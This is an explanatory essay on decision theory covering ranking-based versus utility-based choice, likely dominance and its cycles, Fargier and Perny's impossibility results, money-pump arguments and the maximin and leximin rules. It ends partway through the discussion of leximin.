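# Using a ranking of outcomes as if it measured utility

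## What a ranking says and what a utility scale adds

Decision theory studies how a person's beliefs and values should fit together and guide choice. It describes value in two main ways. A ranking puts outcomes in order from best to worst. A utility scale gives each outcome a number, and the gaps between the numbers are meaningful as well as their order. Rankings are easier to obtain, and people often write them as numbers: first place, four stars, 7 out of 10. Averaging those numbers or weighting them by probabilities causes problems, because the result depends on gaps that nobody measured. Economists and philosophers have argued since about 1900 over how much they can do with a ranking alone.

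### Outcomes, states and acts

Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. An outcome, also called a possible world, is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the chooser cares. A state is a way things may be that the chooser does not control and may be uncertain about. An act is an option, described by the outcome it yields in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a walk, where the two states are rain and no rain. Going without an umbrella yields a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable wet one if it rains, while taking the umbrella yields a comfortable stroll in both states. The chooser has preferences among the strolls and is uncertain about the weather.

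A ranking is a relation between outcomes, "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Complete means that, of any two outcomes, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitive means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. If A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A, then A is better. If each is at least as good as the other, they tie.

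Philosophers dispute both properties. Many hold, for instance, that a rational person need not be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. A common compromise, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, requires only that the chooser could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking transitivity. A relation that leaves some pairs uncompared is called a partial ranking.

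Larry Temkin and others argue against transitivity by pointing to comparisons in which a different feature stands out each time. Speed may decide between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C, so the three verdicts need not be transitive. John Broome replies that a fully described option cannot gain or lose value merely because of what it is compared with. If the comparison changes how the chooser experiences the car, that change belongs in the description of the outcome.

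### Writing an order as numbers

With finitely many outcomes, one way to turn a ranking into numbers is to count how many outcomes each one is at least as good as, including itself. The three strolls then get 3, 2 and 1. Better outcomes always get higher numbers, and tied outcomes get equal ones. Numbers with this property exist exactly when the relation is complete and transitive.

Other numbers would represent the same ranking equally well, though. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I*, number five successive positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, then 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and remark that any increasing series would serve as well, as far as a person's behaviour can show. Replacing one such series with another is an increasing relabelling. The step from fourth to fifth position equals the step from first to second in the first series, but is three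 times as large in the second. Both series give the same ranking, so the ranking contains no information about the sizes of steps. Economists call numbers that represent only the order of outcomes ordinal utilities.

Cardinal utility requires more than a ranking because the differences between its numbers must also be meaningful. Only the zero and unit can be chosen freely, so if u is one acceptable scale, every other has the form a·u + b, with a > 0. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different degrees, but on both, the warming from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the warming from 10 °C to 20 °C. Someone who has only a ranking is roughly in the position of people before thermometers, who could feel that one body was warmer than another but couldn't say by how much.

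Suppose three outcomes have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying by ten and adding five gives 15, 14 and 5, and the lower gap is still nine times the upper one. Squaring the original numbers instead gives 1, 0.81 and 0, and the lower gap is now only a little over four times the upper one. Both changes preserve the ranking, but only the first preserves the cardinal scale, because it keeps the ratio of the gaps the same.

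Even a cardinal scale does not set an absolute level of value or make one person's numbers comparable with another's. Two people might agree on every comparison, including those between gambles, even though the options range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that comparisons between people need further assumptions, and anyone who adds up different people's utilities is already making some.

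### Choice under certainty

If each act leads to one known outcome, choosing an act amounts to choosing an outcome, so a ranking is enough. If three outcomes are numbered 1000, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1, the same outcome still has the highest number. This also holds when only some of the outcomes are available, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can't change which available outcome ranks highest.

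Much of economics turned out to need only a ranking. Vilfredo Pareto replaced measurable utility with a scale of preferences, arguing that observable behavior could reveal the scale but never a unique utility function behind it. Lionel Robbins took up the implications for method. Hicks and Allen rebuilt the theory of demand on the amount of one good that would just make up for losing a little of another, which depends only on the ranking. The usual history of this ordinal revolution, described in Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists*, runs from Pareto around 1900 to Hicks's *Value and Capital* in 1939. Moscati (2013) complicates that history, finding that the modern notion of cardinal utility entered economics between 1909 and 1944, during the ordinal revolution.

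Hicks and Allen also hoped to carry the new logic into the theory of risk. There a ranking of outcomes runs into difficulty.

### Where the ranking runs out

A chooser ranks three outcomes, from best to worst, as Good, Fair and Bad, and must choose between Fair for certain and an even chance of Good or Bad. A patient might face a similar choice between living with a chronic illness (Fair) and having an operation that will either cure it (Good) or kill them (Bad). The orthodox rule is to prefer the act with the higher expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The table applies the rule to three sets of numbers that all put the outcomes in the same order.

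| Good, Fair, Bad | Fair for certain | Even chance of Good or Bad | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.9, 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Fair |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | the gamble |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | neither |

A patient who finds the illness a small burden should refuse the operation, and one who finds it barely better than death should accept. The ranking is the same for both patients. The third row uses places in the ranking as utilities, which makes the choice look like an exact tie. The tie comes entirely from the equal spacing of the ranks, which are one apart however much the outcomes differ in utility.

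Better odds do not remove the difficulty. Suppose Good has utility 1, Bad has utility 0 and Fair has utility u. A gamble that gives Good with probability p, and Bad otherwise, has expected utility p, so the chooser should take it when p exceeds u. The ranking shows only that u is between 0 and 1. So for any p strictly between 0 and 1, the gamble is better than Fair under some values of u that fit the ranking and worse under others.

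The problem also arises when both options are gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one 50-50 gamble has prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has prizes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the top number from 5 to 10 keeps the four prizes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble now looks better.

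### Measuring the gaps with gambles

The chooser in the example lacks the value of u, and gambles provide a way to find it. The method, called the standard gamble, goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The textbook chapter *Utilities* illustrates it with a reader, Alice, who prefers A to B and B to C. The interviewer offers her either B for certain or one ticket from a lottery of 100 tickets, of which 50 win A and the rest win C. If she prefers B, the interviewer raises the number of A tickets, and if she prefers the lottery, the interviewer lowers it, until she is indifferent. If that happens at 75 A tickets, B lies three quarters of the way from C to A, which is 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6 on a scale from 0 to 8.

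The first question alone can show which gap is larger. If a person judges gambles by expected utility and prefers B to the even gamble, the gap in utility between B and C is larger for her than the gap between A and B.

That "if" matters because the procedure seems to assume the rule it is supposed to support. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this worry with a theorem. They started with preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and assumed four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, is that for any three lotteries in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The fourth, independence, is that if B is better than A, then a mixture of B with any third lottery C is better than a mixture of A with C in the same proportion,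 and ties remain ties.

The theorem states that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The proof uses continuity to show that each outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble serves as the outcome's utility. Independence then lets the chooser replace the outcome with the gamble inside any larger lottery. Suppose Fair is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of Good and a 0.1 chance of Bad, and consider a lottery that gives Good with probability 0.25, Fair with 0.5 and Bad with 0.25. After the substitution, the lottery contains only Good and Bad, and the chance of Good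 is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and the chooser prefers the lottery with the greater chance.

Some people find continuity too strong. Many would say that no risk of death, however small, is worth taking for $10. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death. Independence faces a more persistent objection, based on a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s. In one version there are 100 numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option. Many people take the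 sure $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. But in each case the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so independence requires the same answer both times. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money fits the common pattern. Theorists still disagree about whether the people or the axiom is at fault, and the theorem does not settle that, because it guarantees a utility scale only for people whose choices satisfy the axioms.

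For those who do, the theorem derives a cardinal scale from ordinal judgments alone. The chooser only has to say which of two options is better, not how much better. A ranking of Good, Fair and Bad settles three comparisons, but a ranking of all lotteries over them also settles how Fair compares with every possible mixture of Good and Bad. If Bad is assigned a utility of 0 and Good a utility of 1, the utility of Fair is the probability of Good at which the chooser is indifferent between the mixture and Fair.

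Savage obtained a similar result for cases in which the probabilities aren't given. He derived a unique probability for each set of states, along with a utility scale for outcomes, from a ranking of acts that satisfies his axioms. The ranking must cover every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including "acts" that nobody could choose, such as one that yields a wet stroll whether it rains or not.

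### Why work from rankings anyway

Although gambles can supply the magnitudes, one reason to use only a ranking is that it takes less effort. A person can sort ten outcomes with about two dozen comparisons. Placing the eight middle ones on a utility scale, to the nearest hundredth of its range, takes roughly seven more questions for each, even if every question halves the range that remains. These questions are also harder to answer. *Utilities* points out that a lottery is a different sort of thing from its prizes, and that it requires a preference about a probability. An answer may reflect a distaste for gambling as much as the value of the outcomes.

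People also distrust numerical scores. In *Utilities*, Alice and Bob score four books, Alice with 4, 3, 3, 1 and Bob with 4, 2, 2, 1. If the scores record only an order, the two answers are the same, even though Bob appears to think less of the middle two books than Alice does. The standard gamble might place those books three quarters of the way up the scale for both readers. Someone who uses only the order cannot mistake the difference in scores for a difference in how much Alice and Bob value the books. Some people also hope that an order is harder to abuse than a score, and so less subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target when someone optimises it.

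Some values may have no magnitudes to measure. A moral view can hold that breaking a promise is worse than telling a white lie without implying how much worse. A standard gamble would still produce a number for such a merely ordinal theory, but the number would not measure anything. People who hold such a view still have to act under uncertainty, so they need a way to compare acts that uses only the order of the outcomes and the probabilities of the states.

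## Choosing the act more likely to do better, and why this leads to cycles

A person who has only a ranking of outcomes can still compare two acts state by state, because the ranking shows which act yields the better outcome in each state, or whether they tie. The likely dominance rule is to prefer the act that is more likely to do better than the other. If the states have probabilities, act f is preferable to act g when the states in which f does better have a higher total probability than those in which g does better.

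In the example of the walk, leaving the umbrella at home does better if it doesn't rain, and taking it does better if it does. So the rule is to take the umbrella if rain is more likely than not, however miserable a wet walk would be.

Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, trace a version of this rule for gambles with known probabilities to a suggestion by Weaver in 1953, which Lopes analysed in 1981. Artificial intelligence researchers took up a similar rule in the 1990s because they wanted programs to make decisions without numerical utilities. The version in Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), *Decision-Making Under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, also avoids numerical probabilities, using only an ordering of sets of states by how likely they are.

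When only two outcomes are possible, such as winning and losing an election, the rule agrees with expected utility. Let F be the set of states in which act f wins, and G the set in which act g wins. Then f does better in the states in F but not G, and g does better in those in G but not F. States in both sets add equally to P(F) and P(G), so f is more likely to do better exactly when P(F) is greater than P(G). The expected utility of f is u(lose) + P(F) × [u(win) − u(lose)], and the same formula with P(G) gives that of g, so the act with the better chance of winning also has the higher expected utility. With three or more outcomes, the two rules can disagree because expected utility also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in utility between outcomes.

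### Why ordinal invariance leaves no other rule

In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (1999) asked which decision rules a chooser can still use with only a ranking of outcomes and an ordering of events by likelihood. Expected utility requires more information than that and, less obviously, so do some rules that never add or multiply utilities.

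One cautious rule of this kind scores an act by its worst outcome, but discounts bad outcomes in implausible states. Each state has a plausibility between 0 and 1. For each state, the chooser takes the larger of the outcome's utility and one minus the state's plausibility. The act's score is the smallest of these values. Suppose state 1 has plausibility 1 and state 2 has plausibility 0.5. Act f yields the best of four outcomes in state 1 and the worst in state 2, while g yields the second best in state 1 and the third best in state 2. If the utilities of the four outcomes, from best to worst, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, f scores 0.4 and g scores 0.3. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, f scores 0.6 and g scores 0.7. The ranking of outcomes is the same, but the choice reverses because the rule compares utilities with plausibilities, which requires both to be on a common scale.

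Fargier and Perny exclude all such rules with an axiom they call qualitative independence, which later papers call ordinal invariance. It requires the preference between two acts to depend only on which act does better in each state. If f compares with g in every state the same way f′ compares with g′, then anyone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′.

The argument has three other premises. The first is that every act is at least as good as itself, which is hard to dispute. The second is that the chooser can compare any two outcomes, which rules out partial rankings. The third, from Savage, is that the ranking of outcomes does not vary with the state. If x is better than y, then getting x instead of y is an improvement in any state the chooser doesn't treat as impossible. This seems reasonable if an outcome's description includes everything the chooser cares about, since an ice cream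 on a hot day and one on a cold day are then different outcomes. The argument does not assume that preferences among acts are complete or transitive.

These premises imply that the chooser must use likely dominance. Fargier and Perny leave out their proofs, but the central step is short. Take any two acts f and g, and any two outcomes, Prize and Blank, where Prize is the better one. Let f* be the act that yields Prize in every state where f does at least as well as g, and Blank in every other state. Define g* the same way, with f and g swapped. Where f does better than g, f* yields Prize and g* yields Blank. Where g does better, f* yields Blank and g* yields Prize. Where f and g tie, f* and g* both yield Prize. So f* and g* are ranked the same way as f and g in every state, and by ordinal invariance the chooser must prefer f to g exactly when she prefers f* to g*.

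But f* and g* are bets with the same prizes on two events. In Savage's theory, a person considers one event more likely than another if she would rather bet on it. Her choice between f and g therefore depends only on whether she considers it more likely that f does at least as well as g or that g does at least as well as f. Ties belong to both events, so they favor neither act.

Two of Savage's own axioms also follow from these premises, as Fargier and Perny show in their second and third propositions. One is the sure-thing principle, which requires that if two acts yield the same outcome in some state, replacing it with another shared outcome doesn't affect the choice between them. Ordinal invariance guarantees this because the acts still tie in that state. The other axiom is that a person who would rather bet on rain than on snow for a small prize would also rather do so for a large one.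 Without it, "more likely" could mean something different for every pair of prizes. It holds here because changing the prize doesn't change which bet does better in each state.

Conversely, every likely dominance rule satisfies ordinal invariance, so given the other premises, accepting the axiom is equivalent to following such a rule. *Qualitative decision theory* (Dubois, Fargier, Perny and Prade, 2002) develops the same approach for strict preferences that are transitive but may leave some acts uncompared.

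Ordinal invariance, however, rules out more than measuring gaps. In a ranking of ten outcomes, eight lie between first and tenth place, and none lie between first and second. Under the axiom, the chooser cannot use that information or compare either act with a third. A person could reject those restrictions and still use only the ranking, as stochastic dominance and the median rule do.

### A cycle among three acts

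Suppose there are three outcomes, x1, x2 and x3, with x1 the best and x3 the worst. Three acts distribute them over three states as follows.

| | State 1 (probability 0.40) | State 2 (0.35) | State 3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| g | x2 | x3 | x1 |
| h | x3 | x1 | x2 |

Act f does better than g in states 1 and 2, which have a total probability of 0.75. Act g does better than h in states 1 and 3, with a total of 0.65. Act h does better than f in states 2 and 3, with a total of 0.60. So under likely dominance f is better than g, g is better than h, and h is better than f, which is a cycle. If all three acts are available, none is best, because each is worse than one of the others.

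Even apart from the cycle, the rule's choice of h over f is hard to defend. Act f has a 0.40 chance of yielding x1, compared with 0.35 for h, and a 0.75 chance of yielding x2 or better, compared with 0.60 for h. If u1, u2 and u3 are the utilities of the outcomes, the expected utility of f exceeds that of h by 0.05 × (u1 − u3) + 0.10 × (u2 − u3). Both terms are positive for any utilities that fit the ranking, so a person who could measure the gaps between utilities would choose f whatever the measurements were.

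Act h wins because it does better in two of the three states. In each of those, its outcome is only one place higher in the ranking (x1 instead of x2, or x2 instead of x3). In state 1, its outcome is two places lower (x3 instead of x1), but the rule counts that drop no more heavily than a drop of one place.

If all three states have probability 1/3, every act gives a 1/3 chance of each outcome. Expected utility therefore ranks the acts equally, as does any other rule that depends only on the chance of each outcome. Likely dominance still produces the cycle, because it compares the acts state by state, and each act does better than the next with probability 2/3.

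### States as voters

The Marquis de Condorcet found this pattern in elections in the eighteenth century. We can treat each state as a voter who ranks the acts by what they yield in that state. From best to worst, state 1 ranks them f, g, h; state 2 ranks them h, f, g; and state 3 ranks them g, h, f. The likely dominance rule is then a majority vote in which each state's vote is weighted by its probability. When the three states are equally probable, this is Condorcet's paradox, in which every voter has a consistent ranking but majorities prefer f to g, g to h and h to f.

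Other ways of counting the votes don't solve the problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no voting method can meet four modest conditions at once. The method must turn any rankings the voters submit into a complete and transitive ranking for the group. If every voter prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's preference between two options must depend only on how each voter ranks those two. No voter may be a dictator, someone whose strict preferences always become the group's.

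Ordinal invariance resembles the requirement in voting that the ranking of two options depend only on how voters rank those two. It is somewhat stronger because it also requires the method to treat every pair of acts alike. A decision problem has only one ranking of outcomes, rather than one for each voter, but the acts still provide every pattern of disagreement used in Arrow's argument if there are at least three outcomes and the chooser must rank every possible act.

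Fargier and Perny prove that if preferences among acts are complete and transitive, at least three outcomes differ in rank, and ordinal invariance holds, then one state is a dictator, meaning that it determines the preference between any two acts that differ there. If the acts tie in that state, a second state determines the preference, then a third if they tie there as well, and so on. The chooser therefore acts as if she were sure of the first state, except when the acts tie in it.

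Fargier and Perny looked for weaker requirements that would avoid this. Most of the acts in the theorem are imaginary, so they considered requiring consistency only among the acts that someone could choose. This does not help if those acts include every way of assigning three outcomes to three states. Letting the ranking of outcomes vary from state to state does not help either, because the chooser still must combine the rankings from different states. Even if preferences only have to be free of cycles, some state must have a veto, meaning that the chooser never prefers an act that does worse in that state.

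### Probabilities that avoid cycles

With some probabilities, likely dominance does give a complete and transitive ranking of the acts. If the three states above have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, f is better than g, g is better than h, and f is better than h. State 1 is more likely than the other two states together, so the act with the better outcome in state 1 is always ranked higher.

With three possible states, strict preference is always transitive only if one state is more likely than the other two combined. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities of the states, from most to least likely. Suppose act f does better than g in states 1 and 2, g does better than h in states 1 and 3, and f does better than h only in state 1. Then f is preferred to g because p1 + p2 is greater than p3, and g is preferred to h because p1 + p3 is greater than p2. Both inequalities hold for any probabilities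 in that order. Transitivity then requires f to be preferred to h, which is true only if p1 is greater than p2 + p3.

If there is a fourth, still less likely state, the same argument applies. Applying it to acts that tie in state 4 shows that p1 must be greater than p2 + p3. Applying it with states 2 and 3 merged into a single state shows that p1 must be greater than p2 + p3 + p4. Applying it to acts that tie in state 1 shows that p2 must be greater than p3 + p4. With any number of states, each must be more likely than all the less likely ones together, except that the last two may be equally likely. Theorists call such probabilities big-stepped.

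If indifference must be transitive as well, the last two states can't be equally likely. Suppose two states are equally likely, and act a yields x1 in the first and x3 in the second. Act b yields x3 and x2, and act c yields x2 and x3. Acts a and b each do better in one state, so they tie, and so do b and c. But a is better than c, because it does better in the first state and no worse in the second.

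Big-stepped probabilities are rare in practice. The most likely state must have more than half the total probability, the next must have more than half of what is left, and so on. With ten states, the least likely one has a probability below 1/512. The six faces of a fair die do not fit this pattern, and the days of the week on which a parcel might arrive cannot fit it unless one day is more likely than all the others together. Splitting a state into smaller ones can also break the pattern. Dubois and colleagues (2002) conclude that the ordinal method is, in general, "inconsistent with a probabilistic representation of uncertainty".

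### Letting the most plausible states decide

Dubois and his coauthors keep ordinal invariance and transitive strict preference, but they no longer require indifference to be transitive, and they measure uncertainty by plausibility instead of probability. A set of states is as plausible as its most plausible member, so two less plausible states together can't outweigh a more plausible one the way states 2 and 3 did in the three-act cycle.

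To compare two acts, the chooser starts with the most plausible states and moves down one level of plausibility at a time until she reaches a level where one act does better than the other in at least one state. If one act does at least as well as the other in every state at that level, she prefers it. If each act does better in some state at that level, she prefers neither, regardless of how they compare in less plausible states.

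Dubois, Fargier and Perny (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty*, add postulates of unanimity and anonymity to ordinal invariance and transitive strict preference. Anonymity means, roughly, that exchanging two equally plausible states makes no difference. With these additions, the chooser must measure an event's certainty by how implausible it is that the event won't happen, which leads to the procedure above.

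The procedure avoids cycles, but how it treats f, g and h depends on how the chooser ranks the states by plausibility. If she regards all three states as equally plausible, each act does better than each of the others in at least one state, so she prefers none of them. If she orders the states by their probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, state 1 alone determines her ranking of the acts, which is f, g, h, even though its probability is less than half.

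More generally, Fargier and Perny show that when strict preference is transitive, some group of states acts like a political oligarchy. If f does better than g in every state in the group, f is preferable, whatever happens in the other states. If f does worse in even one state in the group, it can't be preferable to g. A large group makes the rule indecisive. At the extreme, when the chooser has no idea which states are likelier than others, the group contains all the states. She can then prefer an act only if it does at least as well as the other in every state.

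When a small group of states decides the choice, the rule gives those states too much weight. Suppose one state has a probability of 0.10 and thirty others have 0.03 each. If the chooser orders them by probability, the rule selects whichever act does better in the first state, even if the other act does better in all thirty of the rest. The same problem arises with seat belts. The most plausible state is a drive without an accident, in which a belt is only a slight discomfort, so a driver following the rule leaves it off.

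Dubois, Fargier and Prade saw these problems from the start, warning in 1997 that the method was either very indecisive or led to "very risky decisions", although its basic principles looked sound. They connected the method with research on reasoning by default, in which a person assumes that a bird can fly until she learns that it is a penguin. That is often a good way to form working assumptions, but a decision may also need to account for unlikely outcomes, as when a driver who expects no accident wears a seat belt.

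### Money pumps

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences do harm appeared in a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014) retells their example of Mr. S., who has cyclic preferences among three academic posts. A dean who knows his preferences could charge him for a series of moves that brings him back to the post he started with.

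The same thing can happen to a follower of likely dominance. Suppose she holds act f before the state is known. A trader offers to swap f for h, and she agrees because h is more likely to do better. He then offers g for h, and she agrees for the same reason. Finally, he offers to return f in exchange for g and a penny. If losing a penny doesn't move any outcome below the next one in the ranking, f minus a penny still does better than g in states 1 and 2, so she pays. She now has f minus a penny, which is worse than f by her own rule because f does better in every state.

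In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) divides the argument into two steps, that cyclic preferences expose a person to exploitation and that this exposure makes her irrational. Critics have disputed both. Mongin adds that even if both steps succeed, the argument does not establish transitivity in general, because preferences can be intransitive without forming a cycle of strict preferences. The plausibility rule, for example, allows a to tie with b and b with c while a is better than c. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010 by replacing the options with lotteries and applying a dominance principle to them.

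The usual objection to the first step is that a person who sees the whole series of offers coming will not accept them all. She can work backwards from the last offer. If she reaches it holding g, she will pay a penny for f. So at the second offer, swapping h for g means ending up with f minus a penny. She prefers h, so she will refuse. At the first offer, swapping f for h means keeping h, so she accepts. She ends up with h, which she prefers to f, and she never pays.

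Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, answered with a money pump that works even on someone who foresees every offer, because the trader keeps coming back. Suppose, for example, that he visits three times. Each time, he offers to swap whatever she holds for the act she prefers to it, for a penny, even if she has refused him before. On the last visit she will accept whatever he offers. On the second visit, if she still holds f, refusing means ending with h minus a penny, while accepting means ending with g minus two pennies. She prefers g to h, so she would accept. On the first visit, refusing therefore leads to g minus two pennies, and accepting leads to f minus three. She prefers f to g, so she accepts that offer and the two that follow. She pays three pennies to get back f, although she foresaw every offer.

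One weakness of this pump is that it relies on working backwards, which assumes that she would still choose rationally, and trust herself to do so, at points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, argue that this worry does not apply to decision problems in which the recommended move always ends the series. It is easy to construct such a problem from f, g and h. The chooser holds f, and she may pay a penny now to keep it and receive no more offers. If she declines, the trader will offer to swap f for g. If she declines that too, he will let her choose between f and h. She would take h in that last choice, and since she prefers g to h, she would accept g when he offered it. But she prefers f minus a penny to g, so she pays at once. She has paid to keep something she could have kept for free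 by declining both offers and then choosing f.

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014) also tries to answer the objection from foresight, by applying dominance reasoning to a modified series of offers. Another defence is to make a plan at the start and stick to it. A person who resolves to keep f, and does so, cannot lose money, but she must sometimes turn down an option she prefers at the moment of choice. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) rejects this defence and argues that money pumps can support every axiom of expected utility theory.

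Levy doubts that exploitation is what makes a person's preferences irrational, because she may find a way to avoid it without changing whatever was irrational in them. He argues that newer versions of the pump, which remove the sequence of trades over time, face similar objections. The choice between h and f is stronger evidence against likely dominance than any pump. The rule favors the act with the worse chance of reaching every level above the bottom, and showing this doesn't require a trader, a series of offers or assumptions about foresight.

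### Models that allow intransitive preferences

Some theorists accept intransitive preferences and try to explain them. Peter Fishburn argued in 1991 that models of such preferences deserved serious study, and he developed several. Regret theory, which David Bell, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, gives a psychological reason for them. A person who chooses one act may later compare what she got with what the other act would have given her in the same state. If those comparisons matter to her, so does the way the acts' outcomes are paired in each state, and two acts that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities need not be equally good.

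Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a formula that covers many such models. For each state, it subtracts the utility of the second act's outcome from that of the first, transforms the difference with an increasing function that treats gains and losses symmetrically, and multiplies the result by the state's probability. The first act is better if these results add up to a positive number. If the function leaves differences unchanged, the formula amounts to comparing expected utilities. If the function makes large differences count more than in proportion to their size, the model fits someone who particularly dislikes large regrets.

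Suppose x1, x2 and x3 have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and the three states are equally likely. Compared with g, act f gains 1 in states 1 and 2 and loses 2 in state 3. These differences sum to zero, so the acts have equal expected utility. Under likely dominance, f is better because it does better in two of the three states. If the person cubes the differences, the sum is 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, so g is better. The same calculation makes h better than g and f better than h. This is also a cycle, but it runs in the opposite direction because one large regret now outweighs two small ones.

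Appealing to regret does not make the cycle easier to recommend. With the original probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the person who cubes her differences still prefers g to f. But f is more likely than g to yield x1 (0.40 against 0.25) and more likely to yield at least x2 (0.75 against 0.65). So regret, like likely dominance, can lead someone to reject an act that has higher expected utility on every scale that fits the ranking.

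These models have more support as descriptions of how people choose. Bouyssou and Pirlot cite experiments by Blavatskyy that support a rule comparing gambles by which is more likely to do better. They also cite Amos Tversky's 1969 work on people who compare options one feature at a time, a method that seldom gives transitive preferences. Fargier and Perny also see the ability to explain cyclic preferences as an advantage of likely dominance, but they consider cycles a serious difficulty for a rule meant to guide choice.

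Bouyssou and Pirlot's model is more general than the formula above. In each state, a first function measures how strongly the chooser prefers one act's outcome to the other's. The measure for x over y is the opposite of the measure for y over x. A second function combines these measures into an overall comparison of the acts, and a stronger preference for an act in any state never counts against that act. The model includes expected utility, regret theory, Fishburn's models and likely dominance. It doesn't require preferences to be complete or transitive, but they must satisfy the sure-thing principle, so the model can't explain the choices in Allais's puzzle.

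Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that a chooser in their model follows likely dominance exactly when she distinguishes at most three sizes of difference between outcomes: positive, zero and negative. If swapping x and y in one state can ever turn the verdict against an act, then the advantage of x over y must count for at least as much as any other advantage. Regret theory also permits cycles, but it allows a large advantage to count for more than a small one, as expected utility does. Tolerating intransitive preferences is therefore not enough to justify likely dominance. Its defender also has to explain why a drop from the best outcome to the worst should count for no more than a drop of a single place.

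## Ordinal rules that avoid cycles

Decision theorists use "ordinal" for two different restrictions. One, ordinal invariance, lets the chooser consider only which act does better in each state. The other requires only that her choice stay the same under any increasing relabelling of the outcomes. *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty* (2009) calls this weaker requirement "ordinal invariance", but "relabelling invariance" is a clearer name.

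Every rule that satisfies ordinal invariance also satisfies relabelling invariance, because relabelling never changes which of two outcomes is better, but the converse is false. A person with a single ranking of all the outcomes can compare what one act yields in rain with what another yields in sunshine, or notice that an outcome is the worst on her list. A rule that uses such facts can satisfy relabelling invariance, but it violates ordinal invariance.

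Acts f and h from the three-act cycle show the difference. In states with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, f yields x1, x2 and x3, while h yields x3, x1 and x2. The argument that likely dominance is the only possible rule replaces these acts with two bets, f* and h*. The bet f* pays Prize in state 1 and Blank in states 2 and 3, while h* pays Blank in state 1 and Prize in states 2 and 3. Ordinal invariance requires the preference between f* and h* to match the preference between f and h.

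But no relabelling turns f and h into f* and h*. It would have to turn x2 into Blank, because f yields x2 in state 2, and also into Prize, because h yields x2 in state 3. A chooser who accepts only relabelling invariance can therefore prefer f to h and h* to f*. Expected utility gives the same preferences on every scale that fits the ranking. Fargier and Perny's uniqueness result does not apply to her, because she rejects its main premise.

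Without that premise, cycles are easy to avoid. If a rule gives each act a value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, such as its worst outcome, then ranking the acts by these values gives a complete and transitive order.

### Judging an act by its worst outcome

Maximin is the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells an example by Frank Jackson in which Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which. The worst outcome of drug A is partial relief, and the worst outcome of B or C is death, so maximin selects drug A.

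Maximin would still select drug A if drug B had only a one-in-a-billion chance of killing the patient. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, remarks that people who followed maximin would not invest or drive. The rule also ignores all outcomes better than the worst one. Acts f, g and h all have x3 as their worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally, although f is the least likely to yield x3 and the most likely to yield x1.

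Leximin breaks such ties. In the simplest form of the rule, the chooser lists each act's outcomes from worst to best, one for each state, and picks the act with the better outcome at the first place where the lists differ. The result therefore depends on how she divides the states. Suppose one act yields Bad in rain and Good in dry weather, and another does the reverse, so that they tie. If she splits rain into light rain and heavy rain, the first act's list becomes Bad, Bad, Good and the second's becomes Bad, Good, Good, so the second act wins.

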